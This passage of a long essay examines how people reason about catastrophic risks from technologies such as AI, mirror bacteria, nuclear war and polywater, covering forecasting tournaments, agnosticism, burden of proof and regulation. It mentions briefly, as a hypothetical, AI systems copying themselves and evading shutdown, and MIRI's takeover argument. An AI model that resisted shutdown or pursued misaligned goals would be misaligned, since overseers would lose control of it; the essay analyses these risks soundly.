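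The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group was more willing to rely on such arguments. This is a disagreement about evidence in general rather than about AI, and no single experiment on AI would remove it.

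### Who has been more accurate so far

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. But the experts' optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 megatonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32, and the real figure was 0.01. The experts' better forecast on AI is therefore not enough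 reason to trust them about catastrophe as well.

In both groups, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-term risk were all close to zero. Track records therefore can't settle the argument, at least until more answers are known in 2030.

By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should raise their estimates somewhat if AI progresses faster. Hadshar reports that those who answered a survey after the tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. The corresponding figures for the experts were 2 and 6 per cent. So even if both groups had agreed that such AI would arrive by then, the experts would still have thought extinction six times as likely.

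Another result is relevant to the argument from past inventions. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The rule works well for forecasting next year's hydrogen prices. Applied to catastrophes, it would always predict that none will happen, and its predictions would be correct until the first catastrophe occurred.

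### Does expertise shape intuition?

If evidence and argument don't explain why people disagree, their backgrounds might. Nielsen thinks that how vulnerable the world seems to someone depends considerably on their field. He argues that there are no real experts on superintelligence, just as there were no real experts on cars in the 18th century. Economists therefore see it as a problem of labour markets, lawyers as one of liability, and security specialists as one of new weaknesses to exploit. Physicists, chemists and biologists who know the history of their subjects have learnt to expect surprises from nature, which economists have had less reason to do.

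He adds that a danger and the defence against it may belong to different fields. Experts on the ancient climate, for instance, often understood global warming well but seemed to know little about capturing carbon. Many of the people most convinced that superintelligence would be dangerous aren't experts in any relevant science and get their intuitions from science fiction.

Nielsen's idea is plausible, and Admiral Leahy's mistake about the atomic bomb fits it, but Nielsen argues from experience and gives no data. The tournament offers some evidence against a simple version of the idea. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. If intuitions came mainly from a person's field, we might expect a biologist to worry about biological risks but not especially about AI. The correlation looks more like the result of a general tendency to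 see the world as dangerous or safe, though the way the organisers recruited experts may have strengthened the correlation. A better test of Nielsen's claim would be to ask the same questions of random samples of physicists, economists, biologists and security specialists who had never worked on catastrophic risk.

Reasonable experts have disagreed this sharply before. Nielsen notes that early in the 20th century, the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. A poll of their colleagues would have shown the disagreement but not resolved it. Better models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached a consensus after testing them against observations.

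Until something similar happens for a new technology, experts are most useful on the parts of the question they have studied. An immunologist's opinion deserves a lot of weight on whether mirror bacteria would escape antibodies, but less on whether they would outgrow ordinary bacteria in a lake. She may know no more than the rest of us about whether anyone will build them. If ten colleagues learnt the argument from her, they shouldn't count as ten more independent opinions.

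## Deciding whether to withhold judgement

Someone who has tested the arguments and listened to the experts may still find that the evidence favours neither yes nor no, and so say "nobody knows". People also say this for other reasons, sometimes without having looked at any evidence.

### Four things people call agnosticism

Before December 2024 hardly anyone outside biology had an opinion about mirror bacteria, because few had considered the question. Others hear of such a danger and refuse to consider it (non-engagement), perhaps because it is upsetting or sounds silly. Michael Kay, by contrast, had studied the problem and judged that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. A stronger claim is that no evidence anyone could obtain would settle the question. This may be true of Nielsen's question about whether some arrangement of a thousand particles would destroy the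 world, because nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the arrangements.

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, not just a lack of belief. A newborn baby has no beliefs about mirror bacteria, but it hasn't suspended judgement about them. Friedman also thinks that people who suspend judgement are still inquiring. Critics reply that people also inquire into things they already believe, as when an engineer who is sure a bridge is safe checks the figures again. Her account is also hard to apply to someone who thinks the answer can't be found and has stopped inquiring.

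The philosopher Sven Rosenkranz argued in 2007 that agnosticism can be a genuine third stance, but only if the agnostic disagrees with both yes and no and would revise that stance in light of future evidence. Such an agnostic claims less than a sceptic who says nobody can ever find out.

The agnostic and the sceptic can both be wrong, so both need reasons. Calculations and measurements rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere, so anyone who says today that the evidence leaves the question open is mistaken. Claiming that nobody can ever find something out is even riskier. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something humans could never know. About 25 years later, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light.

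It also helps to withhold judgement on as few questions as possible. A biologist may have no idea whether mirror bacteria would outgrow ordinary bacteria in a lake but be fairly confident that viruses couldn't infect the mirror bacteria. If she says only that "the risk is unknown", she leaves out what she knows about viruses.

### A half, a third or one per cent

People who decide that they don't know the answer to a question often still want to put a probability on it. The simplest method is to list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". He would say 50 per cent, because the words mean nothing.

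The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone writes the list:

| Outcomes on the list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe, lesser harm, no harm | 33% |
| Catastrophe, 99 different futures without one | 1% |
| 99 different catastrophes, no catastrophe | 99% |

The evidence is the same in every row. The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose the cheapest recipe for ruin costs somewhere between $1 and $1 million. If every dollar amount is equally likely, the chance that it costs less than $10,000 is about 1 per cent. If every tenfold range ($1 to $10, $10 to $100 and so on) is equally likely, the chance is about 67 per cent.

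An even split can also turn ignorance into near-certainty. Someone who knows nothing about ten unrelated technologies might give each a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. They would then have to be 99.9 per cent sure that at least one of the ten could.

Equal probabilities are right for a die because we know its faces are alike, but we have no comparable knowledge about "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

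### Giving a range

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 1 to 30 per cent, that covers every estimate the evidence doesn't rule out. A person who can't justify choosing 5 per cent over 20 per cent includes both in the range.

New evidence changes every estimate in the range. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. An estimate of 1 per cent rises to 9 per cent, and one of 30 per cent rises to 81 per cent. The range has moved up but also widened, so relevant evidence can leave people with a vaguer view than before.

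A person who starts with a range from 0 to 100 per cent can't learn from any experiment short of outright proof, even though that range looks like the most modest choice. However strong the evidence of danger, some estimates in the range started so close to zero that they are still close to zero afterwards, so the range never shrinks.

A range of probabilities may also leave a decision open. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. Judged on expected cost, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent. A range of 1 to 30 per cent includes estimates on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard.

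In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used this feature to argue that rational people should have single probabilities. He imagined someone who is offered two bets on the same event, one right after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both gains $5 whatever happens. A person with a single probability will always take at least one of them, because A is favourable below 60 per cent and B is favourable above 40. But someone whose range is 10 to 80 per cent may refuse A because it is unfavourable at the top of the range, then refuse B because it is unfavourable at the bottom, and so miss a certain gain of $5.

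One reply is that a sensible person would judge the two decisions together. Refusing either bet alone may be reasonable, but refusing both is a bad plan, so someone who has refused A should take B. Elga objects that the earlier refusal shouldn't matter, because once A is gone, B offers exactly what it would have offered if A had never existed. The reply still seems good enough for his case, because people can make a plan and keep to it. It doesn't help with the $5 billion safeguard, which is a single decision. The range doesn't settle that decision, so people need another rule for making it.

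### Giving no number

Others decline to give any probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know the odds and declines to give a figure at least avoids inventing one. They can still make comparisons, for example that mirror bacteria are more worrying than Ice-9, and funders often need only a comparison.

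Someone who refuses to give a probability must still decide now whether to adopt the safeguard. If they could afford it, care only about expected cost and turn it down, they are acting as if the probability were below 5 per cent.

For most questions about dangerous technology, a range is the best of these options if its author can explain both ends. For example, there should be a reason why the lower end is 1 per cent and not 0.001 per cent.

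### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The best-known argument for withholding judgement about AI is the economist Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He begins by saying that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", kept fairly safe by American dominance and without radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and thinks war or rivalry between states may end that safety.

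He then compares AI with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody foresaw these effects at the time, just as nobody at the start of the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow. Cowen thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term. So he declines to argue with the pessimists on their own terms. He writes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" and that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

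Despite his agnosticism, he supports work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the quiet period is ending anyway, so the question is whether people will get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. He also thinks China might take the lead if America waited, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

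### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says he has trouble finding a strong version of the argument, so he tries three reconstructions and tests them on an imaginary case, a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever kill humanity, so our estimate should stay very low unless there is a strong argument to the contrary. Alexander replies that alien starships have no base rate, and that people can pick past cases to suit either side, which is the reference class problem again.

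Counting possible outcomes is a worthless way to estimate the danger from the aliens, because the answer depends on how many outcomes one lists. If extinction is one of 100 possible outcomes, the method makes it 1 per cent likely. The aliens might instead be scientists, missionaries, traders who need uranium for their reactor, or long dead, and Alexander could get the danger below 0.5 per cent by inventing more harmless stories like these.

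The remaining possibility is a rule that any unproven danger has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this rule to doctors saying, at the start of the Covid pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies that could have shown whether it did.

These are good refutations, and the one about the 100 outcomes weakens Cowen's essay. Every specific scenario can be unlikely while extinction is fairly likely, because many scenarios may end in it. If 30 of 100 equally likely futures ended in extinction, each would have a probability of 1 per cent, but the risk of extinction would be 30 per cent. The same refutation also weakens Alexander's claim that any statement about which we are totally uncertain deserves 50 per cent, because that figure also comes from a list of outcomes, in this case two. His own estimate of the risk from AI was 33 per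 cent, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

Alexander is less fair about how Cowen reaches his conclusion. His long quotations omit the paragraph in which Cowen recommends radical agnosticism and supports alignment work, and those about the end of the quiet period. Without them, "take the plunge" seems to follow from uncertainty alone. In the full essay, it depends on the claims that upheaval is coming anyway, that AI will bring large benefits and that waiting would help China. Cowen replied and Alexander answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* mentions that they disagreed partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the essay.

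The full version has a different weakness, which is that Cowen is agnostic about the pessimists' predictions but fairly confident of his own. He says that nobody can predict the medium-term effects of a radical technology, yet he forecasts that the good from AI will outweigh the bad "considerably" and rules out international cooperation.

### A better defence of Cowen

Cowen's best point is that people who reason about the future from scratch are likely to become more pessimistic the longer they talk, whether or not the danger is real. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and easier to describe. Anyone can imagine an explosion, but hardly anyone can explain in advance how millions of people will adapt to a new technology.

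Suppose that enough discussion produces a convincing story of disaster for 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 80 per cent of safe ones. Someone who gave a technology a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and then heard such a story should raise their estimate only to 11 per cent. If Cowen is right about how such stories arise, people who have "argued themselves" into alarm have raised their estimates far too much. They should return to the estimate they had before the story, but his argument doesn't show that this estimate was low.

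Acting on such stories also has downsides. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, passes on a summary of his view that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. If nobody can predict the long-term effects of AI, nobody can predict the long-term effects of restricting it either. Long-term effects then give no reason to go ahead or to stop, so people have to decide based on what they can foresee, such as better medicine on one side and more surveillance on the other. This argument for going ahead is coherent and doesn't assume that everything will be fine.

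The argument for withholding judgement works only if the unforeseeable effects of delaying a technology and of going ahead with it roughly cancel out. A country that delays a useful technology can usually adopt it later, but extinction is permanent. Cowen might answer that a society can also lose its freedom permanently. Either way, people would have to compare the dangers, which they can't do while remaining agnostic about all of them.

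### Saying what a number includes

Some of this disagreement comes from people following different norms when they state probabilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two sets of norms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023). People who follow "inside view" norms report what their own model implies. People who follow "Knightian" norms first adjust for the chance that their model has flaws or gaps they can't see. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at "nearly zero" under the first set of norms and "20 per cent" under the second.

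Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable in complicated subjects, because people may be asking the wrong question. A person in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in 1,000 years might not have known whether a future in which all humans had become digital counted as extinction. The question "how heavy is phlogiston?" has no answer, because phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. And someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would not have guessed computer science, because they couldn't have imagined it.

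When people with these two habits talk, one may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 per cent, the other may reply that nobody can predict the future that well, and they never get round to discussing AI. Ngo advises people to describe their model ("I see very few plausible ways for us to survive") and to say what a figure leaves out. He also suggests splitting an answer into the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false and a remainder for Knightian uncertainty. Someone who answers 5 per cent true, 25 per cent false and 70 per cent unknown has in effect given a range of 5 to 75 per cent for the claim being true, if the unknown part could go either way. Ngo says that people, himself included, tend to add the remainder to "false" whenever they think the other side has to prove its case, a habit he calls unprincipled.

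A reader replied that allowing for a faulty model is reassuring only if you have some other reason to think the risk is low. Suppose a model puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 per cent, but you think there is a 40 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. If you would put the risk at 5 per cent without the model, your overall estimate is 56 per cent. If you would put it at 50 per cent, your overall estimate is 74 per cent. Allowing for error lowers the estimate in both cases but leaves it far above zero. Ord and colleagues used the same arithmetic on collider safety reports, where possible mistakes raised the estimate of a tiny risk.

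Another reader doubted that the dispute with Cowen was a misunderstanding, since Cowen and the pessimists disagree about whether anyone should reason about AI in this way. Ngo accepted that the philosophical disagreement is deep but thought it often matters little once people discuss the details. In a reply that Marginal Revolution (2023) printed, he conceded that researchers worried about AI had published too few formal papers. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought that most people who found it credible would want more research whether they put the risk at 10 or 90 per cent. He is probably right about research, but that difference would matter a great deal in deciding whether to impose a costly ban.

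### The climate after a nuclear war

Institutions can withhold judgement too. In the 1980s, scientists warned that a large nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. Scientists still disagree about how bad it would be. One group calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put about five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere and cool the Earth by more than 1°C for several years. A team at Los Alamos simulated the fires and concluded that most of the soot would stay much lower, where rain would remove it.

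In 2021 Congress asked for an assessment of the atmospheric effects of nuclear wars ranging from a small regional exchange to a war between major powers (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies responded with *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report starts from four plausible ways in which states might use nuclear weapons, according to a passage quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*. It then traces the consequences from the explosions to the climate, ecosystems and the economy.

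They found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and they concluded that the way these uncertainties compound fundamentally limits how precisely anyone can estimate the environmental and economic results of a particular war. Suppose there are four stages and the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all four errors went in the same direction, the final figure would be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, but an error of about a factor of nine would not be unusual.

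The National Academies recommended that American agencies support comparisons in which several teams run the same scenario through their own models. This is a sensible way to find the source of a disagreement. If the models agree when they start with the same amount of soot in the upper atmosphere, the dispute must be about the fires and the smoke. At the launch, speakers asked researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would give a better picture of the likely effects, but people who worry about catastrophe also need to know about the extremes.

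Most of this withholds judgement well, because it identifies which steps are uncertain and what work would reduce the uncertainty. The priorities are less clear. The National Academies call their own list of recommendations "daunting" and say it is uncertain which are the most pressing, so a reader can't tell which result would change the assessment most. Compounding errors are a good reason not to give a single figure, but they are no reason to avoid a range. Even a wide range would help a government decide how much food to store.

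Someone could withhold judgement about nuclear winter and still be sure that a war between major powers would be a catastrophe. Doubts about soot don't affect estimates of how many people the explosions would kill, and the assessment left out radioactive fallout.

### Two tests for an agnostic

One way to check whether people are really withholding judgement is to ask what would change their minds. The committee that reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 named the quantities nobody could predict and asked for experiments on them. Cowen's answer is less clear. In the podcast summary, he says that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, but that would presumably be another long argument about the future, and he has explained why he distrusts those. He could instead name an observation that would change his mind, such as an AI system evading its developers' attempts to shut it down.

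The answer to this question also limits how low an agnostic's estimate can be. Suppose someone says there is a one in ten chance that, within five years, good evidence will lead them to put the risk at 20 per cent. Their estimate today must be at least 2 per cent, because it has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. They can't call the danger negligible and also say they might well take it seriously soon.

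The other check is to ask what they would do differently if they were certain that the answer was no. If they would change nothing, their agnosticism has no practical effect. Cowen narrowly passes, because he would have little reason to pay for alignment research if he were certain that AI was safe. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but this isn't evidence against his agnosticism, because an agnostic could say the same.

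An agnostic can consistently act as if the answer were no if the available precautions are useless, or so expensive that only a high probability of catastrophe would justify them. Anyone who gives the second reason should be able to say roughly how high the probability would have to be, and why the evidence doesn't support one that high. Agnostics can also be inconsistent by acting as if the answer were yes, as when someone says that the evidence on mirror bacteria favours neither side but wants to ban every mirror molecule.

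## Finding the default position and who bears the burden of proof

The default position is the answer people treat as true until someone shows otherwise. Anyone who disagrees with it has the burden of proof, which means they have to supply the evidence and lose the argument if they can't. The default can therefore win even if nobody has argued for it. The question of whether a technology could enable catastrophe can stay open for years, and work on the technology usually continues in the meantime as if the answer were no.

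Suppose a funding agency approves 500 biology grants a year, and its application form has no question about catastrophic accidents. A project goes ahead if the reviewers say nothing about that risk, so they can approve all 500 without believing that every one is safe. If applicants had to explain why their work could not cause a catastrophe, the same reviewers, with the same knowledge of biology, might approve far fewer.

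### The friendly world as a starting point

Nielsen says that many technology enthusiasts find it obvious that we live in a friendly world and refuse to discuss it. He assumed this too for most of his life. He held that science does good on balance, and that governments should restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol or asbestos, and not the basic research that made them possible.

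He thinks this starting point once made sense, because for most of history technology was so primitive that even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult. But he thinks the science of the last hundred years should make us seriously consider that it is wrong.

Nuclear weapons show how much cheaper destruction can become. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and its three explosions in 1945 released about 60 kilotonnes in total, so each kilotonne cost more than $300 million. Nielsen calculates that a later American hydrogen bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne, less than the same energy would cost as electricity. But only a government that already had the factories and the fissile material could build one at that price. The fall in cost therefore weakens the presumption of a friendly world much more when the threat is a state than when it is a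 small group.

Refusing to discuss the question favours whatever the people around you already assume, which isn't always the friendly world. In a group whose members all expect AI to kill everyone, staying silent leaves that assumption in place.

### Why it can be right to presume safety

Most of the harms people fear from new inventions never happen. Nobody can prove that an invention is perfectly safe, so if inventors had to, they could never release anything. Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), gave a similar reason when it rejected a complaint about CERN's LHC collider. It reasoned that nuclear physicists disagree constantly, so scientists could not carry out experiments at all if the state had to disprove every theoretical warning.

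The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that a rule against anything not proven safe would forbid every course of action. A country that bans a vaccine until someone proves it harmless leaves people exposed to the disease, and nobody has proved that the ban is safe either.

These are good arguments against demanding proof from everyone, but they don't rule out demanding it from a few. Suppose one of 10,000 inventions could cause a catastrophe. Demanding proof from every inventor would hold up 9,999 harmless inventions to stop one. If specialists could pick out the 100 most worrying inventions, with a 90 per cent chance of including the dangerous one, they could demand proof from those inventors alone. The other 9,900 could carry on, with a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous invention was among theirs.

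### Arguments from ignorance

Someone makes an argument from ignorance when they treat the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in the 1990s that this isn't always a mistake. If an airport's departures board doesn't list a flight to Lima, a traveller can reasonably conclude that there isn't one today. The conclusion is sound because of the unstated premise that the board lists every flight.

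Walton also distinguished such inferences from presumptions, which people adopt for a practical purpose and give up when someone produces enough evidence against them. Soldiers who don't know whether a rifle is loaded should treat it as loaded, but they are not entitled to conclude that it probably is.

The presumption that an invention is safe can be justified in the same way, as a practical rule for a world where most inventions are harmless. It becomes a fallacy when someone says an invention must be safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous, although nobody has looked. The reverse fallacy is to say an invention must be dangerous because nobody has shown it to be safe.

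As with a null result in an experiment, missing evidence tells us more if people would probably have found it. Suppose we start by giving a technology a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that nobody ever finds evidence of danger in a safe technology or proves that a dangerous one is safe:

| What nobody has found | Chance that they would have found it by now, if it were true | New estimate of the danger |
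|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | 10% | 9% |
| Evidence of danger | 90% | 1% |
| Proof of safety | 10% | 11% |
| Proof of safety | 90% | 53% |

Failing to find evidence, whether of danger or of safety, is informative after a thorough search but shouldn't change anyone's mind much after a poor one. For example, if engineers have tried for years to show that a bridge design can carry its load, and such calculations normally succeed for sound designs, their failure is a good reason to worry.

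The history of leaded petrol shows what can happen when the people who benefit from a default also fund most of the research. In 1926, after several workers who made the lead additive had died, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further study. Robert Kehoe, the industry's medical adviser, said the additive should stay on sale unless someone showed that it was harming the public. The industry paid for most of the research for decades. Kehoe found lead even in people who lived far from any traffic and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe's measurements seemed reassuring because he compared people with others who had also taken in lead from pipes, pottery and industry.

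### Polywater

Polywater is a good example of the reverse fallacy. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a liquid denser than water. Boris Deryagin, a much better-known chemist in Moscow, took over the research. His team reported that the liquid froze at about –40°F and boiled at nearly 400°F, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). Deryagin came to believe it was the most stable form of water, which meant ordinary water would turn into it on contact.

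In June 1969 a respected American team led by Ellis Lippincott reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. They proposed that its molecules were joined in a honeycomb and named it polywater. That October the physicist Frank Donahoe wrote to *Nature* that he considered it "the most dangerous material on earth" and urged scientists to treat it "as the most deadly virus until its safety is established". Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* recounts his fear that once particles of it got into the soil, it would be too late to do anything. He thought the Earth might end up like Venus. One of Lippincott's colleagues received letters accusing him of destroying the world.

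Donahoe's advice on handling polywater was reasonable when he gave it. Researchers had only tiny samples, so they could easily have kept the tubes sealed, and a mistake might have been irreversible. Time's *Unnatural Water* reported that Lippincott thought the danger was slight but recommended care until scientists knew more.

Donahoe's claim that polywater was the most dangerous material on Earth was much weaker. The property that would have made polywater dangerous was also a reason to doubt that it existed. If ordinary water turned into polywater on contact with it, the oceans should have turned long ago. Silica, the material of quartz and sand, supposedly helped polywater to form. Water and silica have been in contact for millions of years, so the chemist Joel Hildebrand found it hard to see why any ordinary water was left. This argument is stronger against polywater than against Ice-9,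 whose seed might need an arrangement of molecules too rare to form by chance. Polywater was supposed to form whenever vapour condensed in a narrow quartz tube, and narrow gaps between grains of quartz are common in nature.

In January 1971 Denis Rousseau, a young scientist at Bell Labs, published the spectrum of sweat he had wrung from his T-shirt after a game of handball. It matched the spectrum of polywater. A Canadian government laboratory made its own samples and concluded that they were mostly a solution of silicic acid, which forms when water dissolves silica. Its report, *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), dismissed Donahoe's letter as science fiction. Deryagin's team found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples, and he later agreed that impurities explained his results (*Anomalous water*, Physics Today).

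Nobody could have proved polywater safe in the way Donahoe wanted, because there was no such substance to test. Scientists ended the scare by making more of the liquid and analysing it, which showed that it was water with impurities. If governments had banned making polywater until someone proved it safe, nobody could have done those analyses, and the fear might have lasted much longer.

### "Extinction is the default outcome"

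Calling an outcome the "default" can also hide a premise. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that "human extinction is the default outcome" if governments don't step in to halt development. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at more than 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response soon.

Used like this, "default" means what is predicted to happen if governments don't act. People can easily start using it to mean that everyone should accept extinction as the answer until someone refutes it. MIRI does argue for its prediction, but people who only repeat the phrase put the burden of proof on their opponents without giving an argument.

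The prediction also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. A kitchen fire will burn the house down by default if nobody puts it out, but somebody usually does. Suppose you accept that the risk would be 90 per cent if developers built superintelligence with today's methods, but you think there is a 40 per cent chance that methods will improve enough beforehand to cut it to 20 per cent. Your overall estimate would be 62 per cent, even if no government did anything. That is still a terrible risk, but you and MIRI would be disagreeing about how fast researchers will learn, and the word "default" doesn't make that clear.

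MIRI also says that developers can't verify that an AI system has particular inner properties, such as good goals. If that's true, we would have no proof of good goals whether the goals were good or bad, so the lack of proof isn't evidence that they are bad. It may still be an excellent reason not to build the system, just as not having checked a rifle is a reason to treat it as loaded. To show that the goals would probably be bad, MIRI needs its separate argument about what training tends to produce.

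Optimists use the word "default" in the same way. Nielsen says that people who dismiss the danger commonly hold that "scientific advance is by default good". They too rely on an unstated assumption, usually that people will notice the harms in time and correct them.

### Defaults in chemicals law

Legislators have to choose a default, because a law must settle what happens when nobody has enough evidence. The United States and the European Union chose different defaults for industrial chemicals.

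Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it could generally start after 90 days unless the agency objected. It didn't have to test the chemical first, and only about 15 per cent of companies' notices included any health or safety tests. To order tests, the EPA usually had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. The act also let some 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market.

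Even strong evidence of harm was sometimes not enough. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the danger.

Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision about the risk of each new chemical before a company can make it. The agency can also order tests more easily, and no longer has to show that a restriction is the least burdensome option. In 2024 it banned the only kind of asbestos that companies were still importing.

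The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information about its hazards, and larger quantities require more information.

| Law | What generally happens to a new chemical if nobody has tested it and the regulator says nothing |
|---|---|
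| United States, 1976 to 2016 | The company can make it after 90 days |
| United States, since 2016 | The company has to wait for a decision |
| European Union, since 2007 | The company can't sell a tonne or more a year |

REACH, the EU's chemicals law, splits the burden of proof between companies and officials. Companies have to supply the data, but officials who want to restrict a chemical across the EU normally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk, so a chemical isn't presumed dangerous until proven safe. Only for the most worrying chemicals must a company get permission for each use, by showing either that it can control the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. This split makes sense because the company is best placed to test its own product and has little reason to do so if it can sell the product untested.

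### The collider lawsuits

Judges placed the burden on the people who feared the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement, since it had contributed about $531 million. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), the judge dismissed the case because the American share was less than a tenth of the cost, and so never had to rule on the physics. The Atlantic Legal Foundation, which opposed the suit, mocked it in *But the World Might Explode* as a recycled attempt to block valuable research. Wagner had made similar claims about an earlier collider at Brookhaven, but that doesn't show he was wrong about this one.

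Wagner appealed and lost. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), said that someone who sues must show a "credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences". The judges' other reason was unrelated to the danger. The United States did not control CERN, so an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN.

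A threat can be credible without being certain. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California applied the credible-threat test to a "probabilistic harm", one that may or may not happen, in *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026). The judge found that the environmental groups had not alleged a credible threat, but allowed them to revise their case.

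American courts have also been much stricter about danger. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which a railway company wanted to stop coal mining that might make the ground under its tracks collapse. The appeals court sided with the railway and said that such a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That case differs from the LHC's because everyone knew mines could make the ground sink, while nobody knew whether the LHC could make a dangerous black hole.

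The German case dealt more fully with how much evidence a court should require. A German woman who lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany to act to limit the collider to energies older machines had already reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger by observation.

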